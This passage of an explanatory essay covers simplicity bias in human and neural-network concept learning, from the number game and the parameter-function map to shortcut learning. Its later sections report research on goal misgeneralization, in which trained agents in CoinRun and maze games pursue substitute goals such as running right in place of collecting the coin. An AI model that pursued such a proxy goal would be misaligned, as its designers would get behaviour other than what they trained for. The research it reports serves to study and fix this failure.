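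"Even number" fits the four examples as well and is presumably a shorter rule. Tenenbaum's explanation is the size principle. If the examples are random draws from the concept, a concept h with |h| members gives n examples the probability

P(examples | h) = (1 / |h|)ⁿ.

There are 50 even numbers in the range and six powers of two, starting from 2. Each example is therefore 50/6, or about 8.3, times as probable if the concept is powers of two. Four examples multiply the odds in favor of powers of two by about 4,800. Each example adds 3.1 bits of evidence for that concept. If the description "even number" is ten bits shorter than "power of two", then "even number" is still favored by 0.8 bits after three examples, but "power of two" is favored by 2.2 bits after four.

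The length of a rule still matters. "Powers of two except 32" covers only five numbers, so it fits the examples slightly better than "powers of two". But over four examples the advantage is only about one bit, which is plausibly less than the exception adds to the rule's length.

The size principle works like the penalty on wide kinds that helped to exclude "liquid" as the meaning of "water". It depends on how the examples were chosen. If the computer had picked numbers at random and then said whether each one fell under the concept, both rules would predict "yes" with certainty for 16, 8, 2 and 64, so the examples would favor neither. The warehouse workers label whatever arrives, so the size principle gives them no reason to prefer smooth cubes to red things. It would give a new worker such a reason if a foreman taught the concept by picking out a few daxes.

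People's behavior in the number game therefore conflicts with the basic version of the proposal, in which the shortest rule that fits past use determines the extension. Their behavior is consistent with a version that counts both the bits needed to state the rule and the bits needed to identify the examples.

### Which language do people use?

These lengths depend on the primitives, the basic terms from which rules are built. Feldman allowed "and", "or" and "not". If we add "xor", meaning "exactly one of the two", Type VI becomes "large xor (square xor black)", which mentions only three features. The hardest of the six types would then have a shorter formula than Type III, which needs four mentions even with "xor". So people either lack this primitive or find it hard to use.

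Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, turned this reasoning into a method. If two possible languages of thought assign different lengths to the same concepts, they predict different patterns of learning, so researchers can check which pattern people show.

In one experiment, 1,596 people online tried to work out the meaning of "wudsy", a word in an alien language. Each participant saw 25 sets of up to five shapes, said which shapes were wudsy, and then saw the right answers, which stayed on the screen. The experiment used 108 concepts, from "circle" to "the unique largest blue object". Participants were right 78% of the time, compared with 56% for someone who guessed "wudsy" at random as often as it was the right answer.

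For each candidate language, Piantadosi and colleagues simulated a learner who prefers short rules in that language but sometimes forgets examples. They adjusted the probability of each primitive to fit people's answers to one sequence of sets, then tested the predictions on another. One language had a single connective, "not both". It can express everything that "and", "or" and "not" can, but at very different lengths. "Not both circle and blue" mentions two features, while "circle and blue" becomes "not both (not both circle and blue) and (not both circle and blue)", which mentions four. People found "circle and blue" easier. Feldman's participants also did better when the smaller group had the label, so that comparison alone doesn't rule out the language, but the method uses the answers to many concepts at once.

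The language that best fitted people's answers had more connectives than logic strictly needs. It could also express "every object" and "some object", but not the equivalents for properties. Piantadosi and colleagues had already reported, in *Beyond Boolean logic* (2010), that people learn concepts that simple Boolean logic can't express.

This partly answers the question of whose language to use, because it replaces an arbitrary choice of notation with one that experiments can support. But the candidate languages differed in their logical words, and Piantadosi and colleagues supplied the words for color, shape and size themselves. Such an experiment couldn't distinguish a person whose basic word is "green" from one whose basic word is "grue", since both would give the same answers until 2100.

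How hard a concept is to learn depends on its features as much as its logic. Goodman and colleagues report that Type II becomes harder than Types III to V when people can't easily attend to the features separately, as with the brightness and saturation of a color. The logical structure is the same, but the irrelevant feature is harder to ignore. Rhesus monkeys also find Type II harder. This fits well with Quine's claim that people start from an innate sense of similarity, since the formula applies only if the learner already divides objects into the right features.

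### What people already know

The language also changes as people learn. Flannagan (1986) had participants learn two categories in succession and varied how the examples of the first were distributed. People found the same second category, whose examples formed several clusters, easier to learn if the first category's examples had also formed several clusters, or had been lopsided, than if they had been arranged symmetrically around one center.

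A defender of simplicity can explain this as a change in the prior. Goodman and colleagues note that a learned concept can become a basic term in later rules, which makes those rules shorter. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis that people prefer short rules harder to test. The hypothesis predicts little if researchers can adjust the language the rules are written in to fit whatever people find easy. Piantadosi and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting the language to one set of answers, then using it unchanged to predict another.

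Background knowledge can also affect how people extend a concept without changing the length of any rule. Suppose a warehouse worker knows that the company collects daxes because they stack neatly. She would probably not count the red egg as a dax, even if "red" is the shortest rule that fits the labels. Knowing the purpose gives her evidence about what the word means that a learner with only the table of features would lack.

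Piantadosi and colleagues chose their 108 concepts by hand, and they allow that people may represent many everyday categories, especially natural kinds, by something other than the kind of rule they tested. Their results are therefore better evidence about concepts like "the largest" than about concepts like "chair" or "gold".

### Common answers and correct answers

These experiments give some support to the evidential reading. Like the participants, the warehouse workers presumably learned "dax" from a few examples. If people who learn this way tend to adopt rules that are short in a language they share, an observer who measures length in that language has reason to expect the workers' rule to be short. That reason is weaker if the observer uses a different language, doesn't know how the workers' teachers chose the examples, or lacks knowledge that the workers had.

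The constitutive reading is harder to test in this way because the experimenters decide in advance which answers are correct. In one condition of the alien-language task, "wudsy" meant that exactly one other object in the set had the same color. After all 25 sets, the simulated learner still favored "some other object has the same color", which is shorter in its language. The two rules give different answers for a set with three blue circles. The learner was wrong about that set because the experimenters had stipulated the longer rule.

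This shows that the learner's preference for a simple rule didn't settle what "wudsy" meant. It isn't a counterexample to the constitutive reading, though, if the experimenters' definition counts as part of the word's use, as it did for the logician who used "+" for quus. Similarly, if nearly everyone who learned "dax" from the eight labels accepted the red egg, that would be good evidence about what the next learner will say. But a worker who rejected the egg might still be right, for instance if the people who introduced the word had defined it as "smooth cube".

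## What do neural networks treat as simple?

A neural network computes its output from an input and a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs fit the labels, and the basic procedure does not measure the length of a rule. But networks with far more weights than training examples often classify new cases correctly, even though most functions that fit those examples would get new cases wrong. Many researchers explain this by simplicity bias, a tendency to settle on low-complexity functions among those that fit the data. Researchers can measure this bias in a network before it has learned anything, whereas psychologists can only test people who already know a great deal.

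### From weights to functions

Each setting of the weights makes the network compute a function, and many settings can give the same one. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) call the mapping from settings to functions the parameter-function map. The probability that randomly chosen weights produce a function f, written P(f), is the share of settings that give f.

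We can work this out exactly for a single artificial neuron that receives two of the warehouse features. Let x₁ be 1 for a red object and −1 for a blue one, and let x₂ be 1 for a cube and −1 for an egg. The neuron classifies the object as a dax if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃ > 0.

If we draw the three weights independently from the same bell curve centered on zero, the neuron computes "red" 10.8% of the time and "red cube" 4.4% of the time. "Red" is more common because it requires a particular sign only for w₁, provided w₁ outweighs the other two combined, while "red cube" requires the right sign for all three. No weights make the neuron compute "exactly one of red and cube".

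Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled a larger network, with seven yes/no features as input and two layers of 40 neurons before the output. Seven features make 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function came up. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), or 1.1% for the most common. If all functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice.

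### Why likely functions have short descriptions

The functions that came up often were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected this because of a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived for many kinds of map. Applied to networks, it is

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Given the map from weights to functions, one could in principle run every setting of the weights through it, list the resulting functions with their probabilities, and give the more probable ones shorter codewords. A function with probability P(f) gets a codeword of about 1 − log₂ P(f) bits, which is 11 bits if the probability is one in a thousand. The codeword and a description of the map together pick out the function, so if the map has a short description, every likely function has one too. The map for an untrained network does have a short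 description, because a short program can read a list of weights, put them into the network and run it on every input.

Since K(f) is uncomputable, researchers use an estimate based on Lempel–Ziv compression. They write the network's answers to all 128 inputs as a string of zeros and ones, and count the distinct patterns that the compression algorithm finds as it reads the string forwards and backwards. The estimate is the average of the two counts times log₂ 128, or 7 bits. (A string of identical answers simply gets 7 bits.)

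This estimate can differ between functions that are the same except for the order of the features. With the inputs in numerical order, "the first feature is present" gets 21 bits and "the second feature is present" gets 28, because the second function's answers switch more often. But the seven-bit difference is small compared with the 128 or so bits that a typical function gets.

The constants a and b correct for what the estimate leaves out. They depend on the map and the measure of complexity, but not on the function. Dingle and colleagues show that a is roughly the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs, divided by the largest complexity estimate. If the largest estimate for the 2¹²⁸ functions were 160 bits, a would be 128/160 = 0.8. They suggest setting b to zero or fitting it to a small sample.

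The bound implies that likely functions must be simple, but a simple function can still be unlikely, as "exactly one of red and cube" is for the single neuron. The bound also doesn't depend on Lempel–Ziv compression in particular. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that likely functions also had short formulas in "and", "or" and "not", much like the ones Feldman used for human learners. These functions also had low sensitivity, meaning that changing one feature of an input seldom changes the answer.

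### Ordered and chaotic networks

These results didn't show that simplicity bias is the reason networks generalize well, because researchers could seldom change the bias much and see what happened. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a way to change it by varying σ_w, the standard deviation of the random starting weights. Their network's neurons apply the function tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. When σ_w is small, the network is in an ordered regime, where similar inputs stay similar as they pass through the layers. When σ_w is large, the network is in a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and the bias toward simple functions is weaker.

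They again used functions of seven yes/no features, and trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until the networks got all 64 right. They then tested the networks on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any 64 labels, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. Networks with σ_w = 1 made far fewer mistakes than networks with σ_w = 8 when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

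The function that the networks with σ_w = 1 learned most often was usually simpler than the target, while the other networks usually learned functions more complex than the target. A strong preference for simple functions can therefore lead to a rule that is too simple, even in this favorable setting. With more training examples, the learned functions came closer to the target in complexity.

The networks with σ_w = 8 did badly even though they too favored simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But a learner can prefer the simpler of any two rules and still usually end up with a complicated one, because complicated rules are so much more numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the network is about as likely to start with a function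 of one complexity as another. Suppose the probability is instead proportional to 2^(−0.9K). A function that is 100 bits more complex is then 2⁹⁰ times less likely, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ times as many functions like it, so as a group they are about a thousand times more likely.

Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern with images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, where larger starting weights led to more errors. They also corrupted a quarter or half of the training labels for the digits, which makes the target more complex. The advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank, as it had for complex targets in the smaller system.

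### Does training have its own bias?

People mostly train networks with stochastic gradient descent, not by drawing weights at random until some fit. Stochastic gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. This process could favor some functions for reasons unrelated to how many settings of the weights produce them.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the functions that training finds with those that random weights produce. They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from different random starts, stopping each one when it classified every training example correctly. They then counted how often the copies arrived at each function, defined by its answers on a test set. They also estimated how often random weights that fit the training examples would produce the same function.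 This frequency is the Bayesian posterior, with P(f) as the prior.

The two probabilities were close for several types of network, common variants of gradient descent, and several datasets, including handwritten digits and film reviews. The posterior probabilities of different functions varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the trained networks mostly found the few most probable functions. The simplest explanation is that gradient descent tends to find the functions that account for the largest share of the parameter settings that fit the training data.

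On the rival view, much of the bias toward simplicity comes from training. Some researchers have reported that networks learn simple patterns before complicated ones and suggested that gradient descent is responsible. Others have argued that gradient descent tends to end up in flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the error. But networks trained by other methods also generalize, which is difficult to explain on this view. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, cite good results from methods that don't use gradients and conclude that the design of the network matters more than the optimizer.

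But the match between gradient descent and random sampling is only approximate. The 2020 comparison used a method that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and other work it cites found larger differences for networks of finite width. Training can also miss a function with a short description, as when standard training failed to find the simple solution that Shaw and colleagues built by hand. The effect of training itself may be greater in large models. Mingard and colleagues wrote in 2025 that much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimizer introduces, beyond the simplicity bias of the untrained network.

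### No free lunch

A preference for simple functions is useful only if the functions people want networks to learn tend to be simple. In 1996 David Wolpert proved that, averaged over all possible ways to sort things into two classes, every learner is right about unseen cases exactly half the time. This result is now called a no-free-lunch theorem. In the dax example, half of the 256 extensions that fit the workers' labels include the red, furred egg, so the red rule and the smooth-cube rule are each right about it in 128 of them.

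Goldblum and colleagues reply that the theorem gives equal weight to every labeling, and almost all labelings are incompressible. The chance that a random string can be compressed by 20 bits or more is at most about one in 500,000. They use trained networks as two-part codes to show that real labels are different. The first part is a compressed copy of the network, plus the program that runs it, and the second part corrects the network's predictions. For most of the datasets they tried, the two parts together were far shorter than a list of the labels.

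Goldblum and colleagues also took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and ad clicks, and turned each row into an image with one pixel per feature. Networks designed for photographs still learned to classify these images well, although neighboring pixels were unrelated. The researchers attribute almost all of this success to a general preference for simple functions.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the theorem rules out a general-purpose learner. It helps less with choosing between two short rules that fit the same labels. The labels on emeralds found before 2100 would be just as compressible if every emerald found afterwards were blue. Labels can also be compressible because the labelers' mistakes follow a pattern, as they did under the red lamp.

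### How design and pretraining change the bias

Designers affect what a network treats as simple, often without meaning to. Increasing σ_w, which sets the spread of the initial weights, weakens the bias toward simple functions in a network with tanh neurons. It hardly changes the bias in a network with ReLU neurons, which output zero when their summed input is negative and otherwise output the sum unchanged. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that random networks with two hidden layers produced more complex functions than those with none, but adding further layers shifted the distribution back toward simple functions.

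What a network treats as simple can also depend on how people encode the inputs, just as the choice of notation affects whether green or grue looks simpler. The single neuron computed "red cube" and "blue egg" equally often when each feature was 1 or −1. If we use 0 instead of −1 for blue and for egg, it computes "red cube" 1.5% of the time and "blue egg" 4.2%. Swapping the ones and zeros would make "red cube" more common instead.

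Language models have a similar bias before training. Goldblum and colleagues had untrained copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generate strings of ten symbols, and measured a string's complexity by the length of the pattern it repeated. Simple strings were exponentially more common than complex ones. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, strengthened this bias.

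They also tested GPT-3, a larger model from 2020, on number sequences generated by short formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability the model gave a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, and the larger versions favored simple sequences more strongly than the smaller versions did. Newer models are trained far more, so their preferences may differ from those of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

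### The network as a reference machine

A network's design and training play much the same role as the reference machine in Kolmogorov complexity. The weights correspond to a program, and the parameter-function map corresponds to the computer that runs it, so −log₂ P(f) is a kind of description length. For the single neuron with inputs of 1 and −1, "red" takes 3.2 bits and "red cube" takes 4.5. Researchers can measure these lengths, so each network provides a definite language for the predictive reading of the simplicity proposal.

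The comparison is limited, though, because the invariance theorem, which bounds how much description lengths can differ between two universal machines, has no counterpart for neural networks. A network of fixed size generally can't run an interpreter for another network. Changing only the scale of the weights can greatly change a function's length. If the most common function in the networks with σ_w = 1 has a probability of about 1%, as it does with ReLU neurons, its length is between six and seven bits. With σ_w = 8, the estimated length of the simplest functions is about 45 bits.

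A network also can't compute some functions that have very short programs. Goldblum and colleagues point out that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation for each input. This prevents them from carrying out many simple algorithms that would generalize well, such as those that repeat a step as many times as the input requires. Such an algorithm may have no short equivalent in a transformer, or none at all, even though its program is short.

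Pretraining makes the comparison less informative in another way. Dingle and colleagues describe a map that multiplies a string of 32 bits by a table of random numbers and turns each result into a 0 or a 1. More than half of the inputs map to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but these likely outputs are no simpler than the rest. The bound doesn't hold because the table takes many bits to describe. If we treat a pretrained model as the starting point for learning a new concept, its weights are a table of this kind, with billions of entries. The argument about codewords then shows only that the functions the model is likely to learn have short descriptions given those weights.

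## When does a network's simplest solution miss the intended concept?

Because neural networks tend to learn simple functions, they can learn the wrong concept even when people have labeled every training example correctly. This can happen when two features predict the labels equally well but people meant only one of them. The network will probably use the simpler feature. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the labels in training but stops predicting them when conditions change, like the snow behind the wolves in Franklin and colleagues' illustration.

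### Zeros with cars, ones with trucks

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built 50,000 training images to study this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. One class paired the digit 0 with cars and the other paired the digit 1 with trucks, so either half of an image was enough to classify it.

Four standard image classifiers all learned to use only the digit. Shuffling the vehicles among the test images hardly changed the networks' outputs, but shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The vehicles were learnable, since GoogLeNet, one of the four, classified 95.4% of them correctly when it trained on vehicles alone.

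In artificial data, Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces the boundary needed to separate the classes. When one simple feature and 249 complex ones each predicted the label perfectly, the network used only the simple one. When the simple feature was right only 95% of the time and each complex one was always right, the networks still relied on the simple one and got about 95% of new examples right. Without the simple feature, they reached 100%. Combining several independently trained networks didn't help much, because none of them used the complex features.

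Nothing in the images of digits and vehicles makes "car" a better interpretation of the labels than "zero". The networks missed the concept only if the people who supplied the labels were sorting vehicles. On the constitutive reading, "zero" would be the correct rule even then, at least if past use consists only of the labels. That is hard to accept if those people would reject the rule as soon as they saw a one next to a car.

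Most of this evidence comes from partly artificial images. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, explain that researchers used such images because they lacked a general definition of a feature. They rigorously define simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer and show that these networks have it. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can do harm even without an obvious shortcut. Even with balanced data, a network can do worse on one group of examples than another because the first group is more complex for the network.

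### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps and rewarded it only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right end of the level. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

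Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent remains capable in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. The reward was correct throughout training, as were the labels for the digits and vehicles.

Several goals fit the agent's behavior, including moving right and reaching the end wall. To tell these apart, the researchers let the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, had its highest estimates at positions just before the wall. So the critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin.

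Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal if that goal uses simpler features or provides more frequent feedback. Frequency may matter more in another of their games, where an agent earned reward by opening chests with keys. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. When keys became plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although it could use only half. "Collect keys" isn't obviously a simpler goal than "open chests", but an agent has to get a key before it can open a chest.

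A few exceptions in training can make a large difference. When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin in new levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the CoinRun experiment and reports that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the training levels was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in new ones. More variation was necessary in a maze game where the reward was cheese in the upper right corner. The agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in a fairly large region.

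If the training levels contain no exceptions, the reward can't rule out the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states this as a general lemma: if a training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new conditions.

### How many labels a shortcut survives

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use the two-part code to predict when a network will give up a shortcut. Under a rule p, each label y for an example x again costs −log₂ p(y|x) bits. Averaged over the true probabilities p*, this cost has two parts:

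average cost per label = H(p*) + D(p),

where H(p*) is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities, and D(p) is the excess cost of using p instead. Every rule has to pay H(p*) for each of the N labels, so that part doesn't affect the choice between rules. The best rule is the one that minimizes

L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the length of the rule, which doesn't grow with N. If rule 2 is longer than rule 1 but more accurate, it becomes the better choice when N exceeds

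(L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂).

Suppose a network has to tell wolves from foxes in pictures from automatic cameras, and it can use one of three rules (the numbers are invented). The first rule uses the background, takes 100 bits to describe, and agrees with 80% of the labels. The intended rule uses the animal's shape, takes 1,000 bits, and agrees with 95%, since some animals are hard to make out. The third rule also identifies the camera from details of the scenery and uses which animals live near it. It takes 10,000 bits and agrees with every label. If a rule is right with probability q, encoding the labels with its help takes an average of −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits per label, which is 0.722 for the background rule, 0.286 for the shape rule, and zero for the camera rule. The table gives the total number of bits for each rule and the labels together.

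| Rule | 1,000 pictures | 10,000 pictures | 100,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 822 | 7,319 | 72,293 |
| Animal's shape | 1,286 | 3,864 | 29,640 |
| Shape and camera | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The intended rule has the lowest total only between about 2,070 and 31,400 pictures. The background rule has a lower total with fewer pictures, and the camera rule has a lower total with more, though it may fail when somebody moves the cameras. A network can therefore miss the intended concept because the concept is too complex, or because a more complex rule predicts the labels better. More data of the same kind helps in the first case but does harm in the second.

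There may also be no number of pictures at which the intended rule needs the fewest total bits. If the shape rule took 8,000 bits instead of 1,000, the background rule would need the fewest up to about 13,700 pictures, and the camera rule would need the fewest after that.

The formula also shows why exceptions matter. If two rules predict every label equally well, as with the digits and vehicles, D₁ − D₂ is zero and the formula favors the shorter rule no matter how many labels there are. The formula doesn't strictly apply to CoinRun, where an agent earns rewards rather than matching labels. But placing coins randomly in 2% of the levels plausibly has a similar effect, because the total reward lost by following "go right" grows with the amount of training.

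It is less clear whether the formula explains why Shah and colleagues' networks kept using a feature that was right 95% of the time. That feature was uninformative for a tenth of the examples, so relying on it added 0.1 bits per label. If a more accurate rule took 10,000 more bits to describe, switching to it would shorten the total description only if there were more than 100,000 labels. The networks may have had too few examples, or training may have failed to find the shorter description.

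### Measuring a rule by how fast a network learns it

To test their account, Marty and colleagues had to estimate L(p) for rules that networks learn. They used prequential coding, in which a sender transmits the labels one at a time. The sender and the receiver train identical networks on the labels sent so far and use them to encode the next one. Early labels are expensive because the networks have learned little. Later labels become cheaper, until they cost about as much as they would with a fully trained network. The length of the final rule is the total extra cost along the way:

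L(p_N) ≈ Σ [ −log₂ p_i(y_i|x_i) + log₂ p_N(y_i|x_i) ],

where p_i is the network trained on the labels before the i-th and p_N is the final network.

Suppose each of the first 100 labels takes 1 bit to encode, each of the next 200 takes 0.5 bits, and each later one takes 0.1 bits. The final network would encode every label in 0.1 bits, so the first 100 labels took an extra 0.9 bits each and the next 200 an extra 0.4 bits each. The rule's length is the sum of these extra bits, 90 + 80 = 170. A rule is simple by this measure if the network can learn it from few examples.

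Retraining a network after every label would take too long, so Marty and colleagues retrained it at exponentially growing intervals. They measured each feature separately by shuffling all the others, which left the network only that feature to learn from.

Like the other measures of simplicity for networks, this one depends on the learner. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining could make the intended rule simpler by this measure, so that a network would adopt it with fewer examples. The measure is also closely related to what it is meant to predict, since both depend on how quickly a network learns. But the theory could still have been wrong, because it uses measurements of each feature alone to predict which feature a network will use when several compete.

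### Colored digits with watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits. The task was to say whether a digit was below five, and they treated the digit's shape as the intended feature. They divided the images into two groups, which they call environments. In one environment, digits labeled "low" were green and those labeled "high" were red. In the other, the colors were reversed.

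Some images also had a watermark, a column of 32 binary pixels at the edge. Each environment had its own list of watermark patterns. A network that memorized both lists could identify an image's environment and then infer the label from the color.

The researchers compared two scenarios:

- **Color against shape.** Three quarters of the images came from one environment, and there were no informative watermarks. Color alone predicted 75% of the labels, while shape predicted all of them. The theory predicts that networks will use color when they have little data and shape when they have more.
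- **Shape against watermark.** Half of the images came from each environment, so color alone was useless. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, which left shape right 85% of the time. A watermark and color together matched every label, including the flipped ones, but a network had to memorize 100 patterns to use them. The theory predicts that networks will use shape with a moderate amount of data and watermarks with a lot.

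They trained small networks with two hidden layers on datasets of different sizes. To find out which feature a network used, they shuffled each feature in turn among the test images and measured how much accuracy fell.

The networks switched features at about the dataset sizes the theory predicted. When the researchers made color less reliable, the networks switched to shape with less data. When they made the lists of watermarks longer, the networks needed more data to switch from shape to watermarks. Across all settings, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. Marty and colleagues also found that the predicted and observed sizes were close to equal, which a high correlation alone would not show.

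The researchers acknowledge several limits. The theory assumes that each candidate rule uses different features, so it predicts sudden switches between rules. The networks changed gradually and probably combined features for a while. Real tasks often have many interacting features that each partly predict the labels. The researchers used only small networks and simple images because estimating a rule's length requires training many networks from scratch. They used separate scenarios to study the two ends of the range in which the intended feature wins.

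Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the amount of training data can keep a network from learning a complex but unreliable rule. This is hard to use as advice, because judging whether a network has had too little data or too much requires knowing which feature people intended. Collecting more varied data is usually safer than collecting more of the same. For example, pictures of wolves on grass make a rule based on the background less accurate, so a network should stop relying on it sooner.

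### Training a network to disagree with itself

A network could learn several rules rather than one, and people could then choose the intended rule. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) developed a method for this in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. In their example, the training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand. One classifier could go by the animal and another by the background, and both would fit all the training labels. Labeling one picture of a cow in the desert would show which classifier is right.

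The network has several output layers, or heads, that share the rest of its structure. It trains on the labeled pictures and on unlabeled pictures from the new conditions. Training minimizes

Σ L_xent(f_i) + λ₁ Σ L_MI(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ L_reg(f_i),

where f_i is the i-th head, the middle sum runs over pairs of heads, and λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much the second and third terms count. The terms work as follows:

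- L_xent is the usual penalty for getting labeled pictures wrong, so every head has to fit past use.
- L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabeled pictures, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. It is zero if the answers are statistically independent.
- L_reg penalizes a head if its mix of answers on the unlabeled pictures is far from an expected mix. It prevents a head from calling every new picture a camel, for example.

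Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't work, because a head could give the opposite of another head's answer for every new picture while using the same feature. Penalizing mutual information discourages this as well as agreement. If each of two heads answers "cow" for half the pictures, their mutual information is one bit whether they always agree or always disagree.

In the second stage, people choose a head by labeling a few of the unlabeled pictures the heads disagree about most. The method keeps the head that gets the most of these right. Lee and colleagues mostly used two heads and 16 labels, but with the images of digits and vehicles, one label was enough to find the better head. The method was right more than 75% of the time on new combinations of digits and vehicles, while standard methods did no better than chance. People can also choose a head without new labels by looking at which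 part of a training image each head relies on.

In another test, every water bird in the training pictures was on water and every land bird was on land. Lee and colleagues measured each classifier's accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. Their method reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of networks. On photographs of celebrities, however, their method reached 55% on its worst group, while another method reached 81% when the researchers tuned it with group labels.

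Simplicity plays a smaller role in this method than in the simplicity proposal. Only one head can learn the simplest rule, so the others have to learn something else, and people's answers determine which head to keep.

Methods of this kind are also highly sensitive to how their unlabeled pictures are distributed, according to *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. One possible reason is that the loss can penalize the pair of rules that people want the network to find. Suppose half the unlabeled pictures show cows, and animal and background match in 90% of them. A perfect animal head and a perfect background head then have a mutual information of 0.53 bits, which the loss penalizes. If animal and background match in only half the pictures, the penalty disappears.

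Researchers are still working on how to make heads disagree in the right places. For cases where a shortcut predicts every training label, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, propose learning a set of concepts that disagree selectively. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) finds that minimizing some losses used to encourage disagreement need not maximize it, even with unlimited data, and proposes a loss without this flaw.

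### One bit about the coin

Armstrong's work on concept extrapolation uses the same two stages, which Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied to *CoinRun*. They first trained a standard agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It got the coin in 59.1% of levels with randomly placed coins. A policy that always moved right got it in 55.5%, so the trained agent was probably picking up most of its coins by accident.

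Their own agent explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward. An algorithm compared what the agent saw there with its training data and produced two candidate goals, reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. One "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two goals and got the coin in 65.4% of levels. For a second agent, a person looked at one image typical of each goal and picked the one that showed success. After more training on the chosen goal, this agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels.

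Armstrong and colleagues say the method uses no new reward information in the new levels. This is true for the prudent agent, but the person's choice between the two images provides one bit of information about which reward is correct. The algorithm is also proprietary, so the result is hard for others to check. The better agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead changes which levels an agent trains on. An agent's regret in a level is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward it gets. Training to minimize the largest regret makes the agent practice in levels where pursuing the wrong goal loses the most reward. Nobody has to identify the wrong goal or those levels in advance. But the method needs levels that distinguish the goals, and the rewards in those levels must be correct. According to the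 paper, rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases, and the method needs other assumptions if no such level is available before deployment.

### When people have no answer to give

All these remedies assume that someone knows the right answer in the cases that distinguish the rules. That is reasonable for a coin or a cow in the desert, but less so for "liberty" or "harm", where people may never have considered the new case or may disagree about it. Choosing the pictures on which heads disagree most could make this worse, because those may be the cases people are least sure about. If people's answers vary from day to day, a few labels will select a head more or less by chance.

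Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. They call this goal misgeneralization only if the agent is meant to collect lines rather than gems, and the training reward doesn't determine which goal was intended. A designer who had never thought about gems might have no answer either, and if asked, she would then have to make a decision rather than report what she had meant.

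Keeping several rules may be better than choosing one in such cases. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) studies groups of models that learn from labelers who disagree. It finds that preserving disagreement among the models works best when the labelers interpret the material differently, and that reducing it is better when the disagreement comes from the makeup of the dataset, such as an extreme imbalance between labels. The right choice therefore depends on why the labelers disagree, which the labels alone may not show.

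## How do language models extend a narrow lesson?

The networks that learned "zero" instead of "car", or "go right" instead of "get the coin", started from random weights. Language models train on an enormous amount of text before people fine-tune them, or train them further on a smaller set of examples. By then they already have many concepts, and one of those may fit the examples while covering far more than the lesson was about.

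### Insecure code

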